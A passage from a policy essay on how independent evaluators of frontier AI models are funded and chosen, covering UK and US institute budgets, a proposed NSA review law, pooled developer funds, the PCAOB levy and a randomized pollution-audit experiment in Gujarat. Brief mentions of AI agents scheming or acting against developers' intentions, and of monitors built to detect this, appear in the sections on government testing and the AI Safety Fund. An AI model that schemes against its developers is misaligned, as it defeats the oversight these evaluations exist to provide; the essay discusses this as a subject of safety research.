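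Thurnherr and colleagues expect grants to encourage experiments and let several groups check the same result, but they also expect weaker quality control and less public accountability. Governments do attach conditions to their funding. For example, the draft 2027 bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* would require the Commerce Department's inspector general to review how recipients spend grant and contract money. Such checks protect taxpayers, but they take up a larger share of a small evaluator's time than of a large contractor's.

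### British and American budgets

UK AISI has one of the larger public budgets for testing AI. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If this were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

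Most of this money stays inside government. The AI Security Institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, much less than its budget for a single year. Those grants also pay for research in general, so only part of the money is likely to reach organisations that test unreleased models.

The American government spends far less. Congress provided $10 million for CAISI in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was the maximum, since the statement accompanying the law allowed "up to" that amount, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The money came out of $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)).

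CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The much larger figures in discussions of CAISI are amounts that Congress might authorise. Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorisation permits spending up to a stated amount, and an appropriation, which Congress usually passes each year, supplies the money. An agency with an authorisation of $100 million might still receive $10 million, or nothing.

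The $100 million figure comes from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would authorise that amount for CAISI each year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to large developers and the private bodies that audit them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

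Obernolte's separate AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports instead that a rule against exceeding a spending ceiling blocked the increase before anyone formally introduced it. The committee's record lists the amendment as offered and withdrawn, though the ceiling may well explain why he withdrew it.

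Even the full $100 million would go to CAISI. Under the discussion draft, large developers would have to retain a licensed private auditor, so the auditor's income would still come from the company it audits. The auditor might also have to pay CAISI a fee. Other parts of the draft could help outsiders. It would create a programme for government laboratories and private organisations to test AI systems together, but users would have to reimburse the national laboratories unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. It would also fund prizes and grants for designing benchmarks, but these would measure how well AI can automate jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

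In March 2024, after a public consultation, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*. Respondents had complained that there were too few qualified people, that evaluators lacked money, data and computing power, and that developers could capture the auditors they hired. NTIA recommended more federal support for independent auditing and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It suggested direct help with access to models, education, research funding, prizes, data and computing. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate models, as a backstop if private auditors fell short.

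The government has done more to keep its own testing body as a backstop than to support independent auditors. It renamed the body, then called the AI Safety Institute, and kept its appropriations flat. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reported that a House bill for 2026 included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers and data. An evaluator could use these computers to develop tests, but it would still need money to pay its staff and a developer's permission to run the tests on an unreleased model.

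### Government testing in place of outside evaluators

Some lawmakers would rather have the government do the most sensitive testing itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued on 17 November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported.

A week earlier he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced the American AI Security Act. Under the bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that might enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological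 or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead without them if the government missed its deadline.

The bill goes well beyond an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access, and it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

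Gottheimer is right that outside evaluators have little capacity, since even METR is small. But part of the problem is that developers give them little time, as with SecureBio's test of Astra. A law could give outside evaluators the same 30 days that this bill would give the NSA.

The government is short of experts too. According to FedScoop, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. The NSA has long experience of cyber operations, but it would need different experts to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Because of the deadline rule, a staff shortage could let dangerous models go through without a finished review.

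Governments can build strong teams if they spend enough. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into these documents, so they are an imperfect measure of each body's work, but the difference is consistent with the gap in funding.

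Thurnherr and colleagues agree that private organisations cannot easily do large-scale work with classified material, and cannot do it at all with some of the most sensitive material. However, they warn against overestimating how much evaluation work needs such material. For example, an evaluator does not need to see any secrets to test whether a model gives useful help with laboratory methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small cleared group in the intelligence services could use classified threat information to improve the tests, but would not write them. The evaluators would then publish a general rating, give confidential findings to the developer and keep dangerous details classified.

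Replacing outside evaluators with government testing would also leave gaps. The reviews that MeriTalk describes cover weapons and cyber attacks, but METR and Apollo also study whether a model might act against its developer's intentions. If the NSA classified most of its findings, hospitals and foreign governments could not act on them, so the government would have paid for an evaluation without providing the public good that justified the expense. Government testing therefore works better alongside outside evaluation, especially for questions that need secret evidence.

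CAISI's independence from developers is also in doubt, even though none of them pays for its work. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. She concludes that its evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. CAISI needs developers' permission to test their models, so it has reason to avoid upsetting them, much as METR does. Its liaison role may add to this pressure by rewarding good relations.

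These arrangements give CAISI a reason for bias, but they don't show that it has softened any result. UK AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, yet it finds weaknesses that companies acknowledge. A legal right of access would reduce CAISI's dependence more than extra money would.

Public bodies can also come to depend on developers for computing and access to models. Britain's new biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, but replacing them could be expensive for the initiative. That dependence matters less here because the initiative uses AI to detect biological threats, but a body that tests its suppliers' models would be unwise to rely on credits in the same way.

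### Political pressure through budgets

Public funding replaces some of an evaluator's dependence on developers with dependence on politicians. In the earlier inequality, *F* becomes the evaluator's future budget and *q* the added chance of losing that budget after an unwelcome report. This could bias findings in either direction, since a government that wants rapid growth in AI may prefer mild findings, while one in dispute with a particular company may prefer harsh findings about that company.

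CAISI's recent history shows that politicians can exert a lot of control over a testing body without cutting its budget. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

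Control over publication may matter more than money. An evaluator that loses a tenth of its budget can test fewer models, but if it cannot publish its results, the public learns nothing from its tests. CAISI's findings may not have much influence inside government either. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable days before the Commerce Department blocked them, but presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence on what happened.

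Politicians can change an evaluator's mandate as well. In June 2026, the committee working on the AI Security and Innovation Act voted to give CAISI the extra task of assessing AI systems that do AI research on their own. This was reasonable, since such systems could speed up other risks, but the committee left the proposed authorisation at $20 million. Obernolte himself said that CAISI would have too many responsibilities for that amount.

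Yearly appropriations make it hard to plan. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, but Congress rejected the cut, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. For 2027 the administration requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, down from $843.9 million, and this time the House bill went slightly lower, to $725.4 million (NIST (2026)), which would be a cut of about 14%. CAISI might be spared, but its managers cannot be sure of that when they try to hire a specialist who has an offer from a developer.

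In mid-November, six weeks into the 2027 budget year, Congress had still not settled the matter. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reported that Congress might have to pass a stopgap. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's spending, which makes it hard for an agency to expand even when both parties want it to.

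Outside evaluators that depend on government grants are exposed to the same politics. A government can cancel a grant or decline to renew it, and a small non-profit may have to lay off its staff before it finds another donor. The risk of losing a grant can influence such an organisation even without an explicit threat, because its managers can guess which findings would embarrass the minister who approves its funding.

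### How to protect publicly funded evaluators

The simplest protection is to commit money for several years. Britain has come closer to this than the United States, because UK AISI's planned budget runs to 2029/30. But a later government could change this plan, and UK AISI is a directorate of DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so ministers control more than its budget. The American bill to put CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly drop its duties, but would not guarantee an appropriation.

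An endowment would give stronger protection. The government would pay a lump sum, and the evaluator would fund its work from the returns. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $375 million to produce CAISI's present $15 million a year, and $2.5 billion to produce $100 million. Few legislatures would set aside so much at once for a field that barely existed a few years ago. An endowment would also protect an evaluator that did poor work, so the government would need a way to remove bad managers without letting ministers remove them for an unwelcome finding.

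Politicians could set the total for grants and let an arm's-length board choose the recipients. The board would publish its criteria, have experts review applications and give reasons for its decisions. Fixed terms for its members would make it harder for a minister to replace them after a controversial award. However, ministers usually appoint such boards, and many qualified experts will have worked with the AI developers or the applicants.

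An evaluator can also protect itself by having several funders. METR has a mix of philanthropic, British and European money, so no single government could close it by withdrawing support. Hatheway proposes a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, funded by governments and philanthropists. Having several funders works best if they decide separately, because ten grants from departments of the same government could all disappear after one election.

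Steady funding is of limited use if developers can still refuse access. Nguyen and colleagues propose to "bind funding to access" in a possible American body that would oversee frontier AI and be funded by the industry. Each developer would sign a multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. It could not quietly withdraw one while continuing to provide the other.

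Such an agreement would stop a developer from gradually reducing what evaluators can examine while still paying its contribution on time and taking credit for it. But a developer willing to break the agreement openly could withdraw money and access together, which would hurt the evaluator more than losing either alone. An evaluator with a government grant would still have an income if a developer shut it out, so it could say publicly that this had happened. A government could both fund the evaluator and require developers by law to give it access.

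## Pooled funds paid for by developers

A pooled fund hires evaluators with money from several developers, so an evaluator that criticises one of them can still expect work. In the inequality on bias, *q* is the added chance of losing future work after a bad report. How much a pooled fund lowers *q* depends on who pays into the fund, who controls it and whether a contributor can leave.

### How a fund works

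Frontier developers are the obvious contributors, but insurers and businesses that use AI models in high-stakes work could also pay, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, since they cover part of the cost if a model causes damage.

The fund then needs a basis for calculating each contributor's share. Equal shares are simple but burden small developers most. Revenue is easy to check, but a company could train a dangerous model long before earning much from it. Spending on AI is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but a company with several businesses can dispute which of its data centres count. The fund could also charge for the evaluation work each developer's models require. This would be fair to developers that release little, but it would give the others a reason to describe major model changes as minor.

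*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a compulsory fund. Fees would depend on expected workload, with a sliding scale for firm size, and the law would require payment in advance. A designation body would decide which evaluators qualify. An administrator under that body, but with its own governance, would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

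The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. One would pay for assessments of particular AI systems. A second would be a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto that work. A third would provide grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators. The other two would pay for public reports of combined findings and for running the fund.

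The fund would pay evaluators in stages, for example when they finished collecting data and when they submitted the final report. It would check that competent people had done the work and followed the approved plan. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because either bonus could bias evaluators. All four writers are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they belong to the field that the fund would pay.

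### The 0.05% proposal

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler, voluntary fund in July 2025. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which includes spending on data centres and chips. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

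An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would need a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, among other things. It would also approve a set of evaluation methods and revise them as the technology changed. An assessor working with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, so that the two didn't become dependent on each other. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

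Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The arithmetic is right:

- $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million
- $100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

They point out that this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. The comparison suggests that developers could afford the contribution, but it doesn't show what a good evaluation costs.

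Capital spending has since grown a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.05%, they would owe about $363 million, or $91 million each on average. They would actually owe less, because some of that spending is not for general-purpose AI but for things like data centres for ordinary cloud customers. If half of it counted, the four companies would still contribute about $181 million, two and a half times the roughly $71 million that METR raised in commitments.

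Those four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which points to a weakness in basing contributions on capital spending. A developer that rents computing power may record the rent as an operating cost, so it could train a frontier model while reporting little capital spending. The contribution would then fall on the data centre's owner. The fund could also count spending on rented computing, but it would have to avoid charging twice for the same chips.

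The 0.05% rate also predates the plans for embedded evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie calculated. This money is for building capacity, so we can't treat it as the price of evaluating one developer. But it suggests that continuous work inside several companies would need a higher rate, at least for developers with modest capital spending.

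Koivula and Tlaie drew on the example of Germany's TÜV inspection associations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money when an inspector misses a fault, whereas the proposed AI fund would lose nothing directly if an assessor missed a dangerous ability. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, but expect this to be difficult because AI risks are global and could affect many policyholders at once.

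### The AI Safety Fund

The nearest existing case is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million. That total covers the fund's whole life, so the fund is far smaller than the one Koivula and Tlaie had in mind.

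The AI Safety Fund pays for research. In April 2024, it gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, for work on new ways to evaluate models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stated that the fund would support only projects on models that companies had already deployed.

For its second round, the fund invited proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025 it announced 11 grantees, who received more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research was funded to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Faculty, now part of Accenture, to automate red-teaming for biological risks.

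Some of these projects may well use the contributors' models. But none of the listed grants pays for an assessment of a named developer's model before its release. The fund's procedures would not suit such assessments, because about a year passed between the call for proposals and the announcement of grantees, and evaluators often have only days to test an unreleased model. The fund has therefore helped evaluators develop methods, but it has not replaced developers as the ones who pay for assessments.

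The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund independently until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum now manages the fund directly and plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Koivula and Tlaie had cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration, but the arrangement lasted less than two years.

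### Free-riding, withdrawal and competition law

A voluntary fund gives every developer a reason to let the others pay. Suppose four developers each contribute $20 million, and every dollar the fund spends is worth 40 cents to each of them, through better testing methods and greater public trust. The fund spends $80 million, which is worth $32 million to each developer, so each gains $12 million after paying its share. If one developer refuses to pay, the fund still spends $60 million, which is worth $24 million to that developer, twice what it would gain by contributing. Each developer therefore has the same reason to refuse, and if all four do, the fund has no money.

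The fund could refuse to assess the models of a company that doesn't pay. This would pressure developers that want a good report to show their customers, but not those that would rather avoid scrutiny. Some companies do contribute voluntarily, as they have to the AI Safety Fund, because they care about their reputations and perhaps hope to avoid stricter laws. Their contributions may be enough for research grants but not large or reliable enough to support permanent teams of evaluators.

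A developer can also leave a voluntary fund after an assessment it dislikes. The evaluator might keep its place on the fund's list, but if the developer supplied a third of the money, every evaluator would have less work to compete for. The fund's managers will know this when they choose whom to hire, so they take on part of the pressure that a single client would otherwise put on its evaluator.

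Long funding commitments protect an evaluator well at first, but the protection weakens as the renewal date approaches. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back if it dislikes a decision but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

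Competition law is another difficulty, because the contributors are rivals. If they used the fund to shut out a critical evaluator, or exchanged release dates and spending plans at its meetings, they could face accusations of illegal coordination. Koivula and Tlaie expect an independent administrator with advisers from outside the industry to reduce this concern. Letting only the administrator see each company's figures would also help.

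A compulsory levy largely avoids all three problems. Developers cannot refuse to pay or withdraw their money in protest, and they don't need to agree with one another. But a legislature has to pass the levy and can later change it.

### How the American audit regulator collects its money

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has such a levy. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Each year the PCAOB draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, has to approve. The PCAOB then divides most of the cost among listed companies according to their market value. In simplified form, each company pays

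*B* × *v* ÷ *V*

where:

- *B* is the total that listed companies have to provide
- *v* is the company's average monthly market value over the previous year
- *V* is the combined market value of all the companies that have to pay

Companies generally pay only if their market value in the United States is above $75 million, or $500 million for investment companies, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. Brokers and dealers pay a separate share. For 2026, listed companies had to pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to Ho (2026) in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Under the simplified formula, a company with 1% of the total market value would pay about $2.8 million.

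Suppose a similar levy had to raise $100 million from four AI developers. The table gives each developer's share by market value and, for comparison, by spending on general-purpose AI. The figures are invented.

| Developer | Market value | Fee by market value | AI spending | Fee by AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 billion | $60 million | $40 billion | $40 million |
| B | $1,000 billion | $20 million | $20 billion | $20 million |
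| C | $900 billion | $18 million | $35 billion | $35 million |
| D | $100 billion | $2 million | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Total | $5,000 billion | $100 million | $100 billion | $100 million |

Developer A pays more under the first method because investors also value its other businesses, such as advertising. Developer C specialises in AI, so its fee nearly doubles under the second method. Market value would also be hard to estimate for developers whose shares do not trade publicly, because the price from their latest funding round might be a year old or based on a sale to a few investors.

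The PCAOB's levy raises a fixed amount, while the 0.05% proposal sets a fixed rate. If developer A left a fund that split a fixed budget by market value, the other three would have to cover all $100 million, two and a half times what they paid before. In a voluntary fund, that increase could persuade them to leave too. With a fixed rate, their fees would stay the same, but the fund would lose 60% of its income. The PCAOB is much less exposed to this problem because refusing to pay its levy is illegal.

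This levy funds the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, but listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB's experience therefore shows that a government can collect such a fee from an industry, but not that pooled payment makes auditors more honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well alternatives to direct payment work.

New York will soon charge AI developers in a similar way. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million will pay the state's Department of Financial Services "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The provision doesn't set the basis for calculating the shares. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying their share. The law takes effect on 1 January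 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the PCAOB's fee, this money will fund the public office that oversees the companies. A legislature that wanted to pay evaluators could add their costs to the same charge.

### Who controls the fund

A fund that pays most evaluators has a lot of power over them. Developers who can influence its managers could regain much of the control over evaluators that the fund was supposed to take away.

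Developers would have the most direct influence through seats on the fund's board or committees. When the AI Safety Fund began, its advisory committee included representatives of AI companies alongside outside experts and grant specialists, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. The companies know a great deal about their models, and the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) presented their expertise as a benefit. But now that the Forum runs the fund, the contributors' own association controls the money. There is no public sign that they have used this to protect themselves, and a company that wanted to avoid bad news would not be an obvious backer of Apollo's work on scheming agents. However, developers have less reason to interfere with research grants than with a report that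 could delay a release.

Common tests of an evaluator's independence could miss this kind of influence. An evaluator could meet the ownership and payment conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), while receiving all its income from a fund whose board is made up of developers. A law on pooled funding should therefore apply the same conditions to the fund.

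*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan et al., 2023) proposed a body with both developers and evaluators as members. Joint membership makes it easier to coordinate tests and share methods. But such a body would be poorly suited to running a fund that pays for assessments of its developer members, unless other people controlled the money.

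Developers could also influence who is eligible. Koivula and Tlaie sensibly want assessors to have a record of red-teaming, but an organisation can build such a record on unreleased models only if developers give it access, so the companies' past choices about access would help decide who qualifies. Developers could also influence eligibility by writing the standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. If a fund adopted that body's standards as entry requirements, developers would have a say in eligibility without sitting on the fund's board. Under the plan of Kalkar and colleagues, developers could give technical advice on a call for bids but could not vote on who wins. Part of the money would help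 new evaluators enter the field.

Contributors may have more power over the next budget than over any individual grant. The PCAOB's fee fell from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Its total budget fell by less, 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and called the SEC's control of the budget a crucial check on the PCAOB's power (quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Listed companies have no vote on the budget, but they can press the SEC or Congress to reduce it. The cut does not prove that they did, and the SEC also has a duty to prevent waste.

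Even money from industry can fall under government spending limits. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that automatic federal cuts required the PCAOB to hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of its 2026 budget. The PCAOB could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025, so the limits delay spending more than they reduce it. But such a delay could harm an evaluation fund that needed to respond quickly to a dangerous model.

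Setting developers' contributions in law as a percentage of their spending would reduce the need for a yearly negotiation. The fund's income would rise as developers spent more, without anyone having to approve an increase. It would also fall if they spent less, so the fund would need a reserve. Kalkar and colleagues want a reserve in any case, along with independent audits of the fund's accounts and a public body to approve its budget and fees.

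A fund with few contributors may still depend heavily on one of them. In the example above, developer A provides 60% of the money when fees are based on market value. The fund could cap each contributor's share at 40%, which would raise B's fee from $20 million to $30 million, C's from $18 million to $27 million and D's from $2 million to $3 million. A cap of 25% would force all four to pay the same. A modest cap seems worthwhile in a voluntary fund, where A could threaten to leave, but it would achieve much less under a compulsory levy.

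Other organisations have tried several of these safeguards, though not together and not for assessments of frontier models. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust. The trustees must also agree before the trust can end a board member's contract. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, has one committee for research and another for reviewing the results, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The institute is probably the closest parallel for shared research on testing methods. Its independence would be harder to maintain in an assessment that could stop a particular company's product.

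### Philanthropic pools

Donors can pool their money without waiting for developers or legislators. Philanthropic funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which supports METR, employ people who know the field to choose which organisations to fund. No developer has to contribute, so these funds can pay for work that every developer would dislike.

Koivula and Tlaie judged philanthropic money too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's recent fundraising makes the concern about size less convincing than it was in July 2025, at least for the best-known evaluators. Philanthropy is still unpredictable, because donors can lose interest, change priorities or lose their fortunes. Commitments to one organisation also do little for a new one without a reputation.

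Donors also influence which risks receive attention. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He points to people who have moved between evaluators, their funders and AI companies. For example, the head of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and directed Longview's AI programme. Bak-Coleman is openly hostile to claims that AI could destroy humanity. Overlapping careers are also hard to avoid in such a small field, and they do not show that a donor has changed a finding.

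His concern is more persuasive about which questions evaluators study. If most evaluators depend on donors who worry mainly about extinction, they may neglect risks that matter more to other people, such as faulty AI in schools or hiring. Kalkar and colleagues also criticise the focus on catastrophic risks, but they don't blame donors for it. A philanthropic pool could reduce the problem by recruiting donors with different priorities and letting outside reviewers choose some of the projects.

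Some philanthropic donors have their own stake in the industry. AVERI's donors include employees of AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer may want stricter audits because they help it price risk, and a developer's employee may own shares that would fall after a bad report. A fund that pools both kinds of donation should publish how much each donor gave so that readers can judge these interests.

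## Who chooses the evaluator

A pooled fund gives an evaluator little protection if the developer still picks which evaluator the fund pays. If the fund pays $3 million for each assessment and the developer chooses the evaluator, an evaluator that publishes unfavorable findings can lose that developer's next $3 million, just as it would under developer-pays. *q* therefore hardly falls, and evaluator shopping continues.

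Unpaid work has the same weakness. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to give it access, and either could invite another evaluator next time. Someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator to remove this pressure.

### Approved lists and outside choice

The mildest reform is an approved list. A public body or a fund decides which evaluators are competent, and each developer chooses among them. This keeps out clearly unqualified evaluators and lets a developer find one that understands its technology. But the developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator on the list, which gives all of them a reason to be lenient.

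A fund or regulator could choose the evaluator itself. It could then send a biology specialist to a model with worrying results in biology, and a developer could not drop an evaluator for a harsh report. However, developers would have reason to lobby the fund or regulator, and evaluators would have reason to please it. When the SEC considered a similar system for credit ratings, it asked in its *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) whether a rating agency might issue the rating that the assigning board favoured in order to get more work.

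Random assignment removes most of that discretion. The authority decides which evaluators are qualified, then assigns each job by lottery. Lobbying can't affect the draw, although developers can still try to influence which evaluators are included in it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside assignment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

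In Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own auditors, but had to choose them from a list of firms the regulator had certified. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove a firm from the list for a false report.

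Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire and pay their auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

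- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

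Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the control factories, whose auditors did not expect it. The repeat readings showed that auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, fine suspended particles, auditors reported 93% of the control factories as compliant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

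The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditing firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new system. This suggests that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour, rather than the new system attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

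About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the control factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and it was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. Part of the average effect also comes from a few control factories with very high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

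### How far the result applies to frontier models

The researchers introduced three parts of the system together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. They added pay for accuracy a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported then rose sharply. This suggests the pay had its own effect, but a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomized one.

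Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but factories still chose them, factories would keep looking for lenient ones. If an outsider assigned the auditors but nobody repeated their measurements, a factory could pay its auditor on the side for a better report. A legislature that adopted only random assignment therefore shouldn't expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

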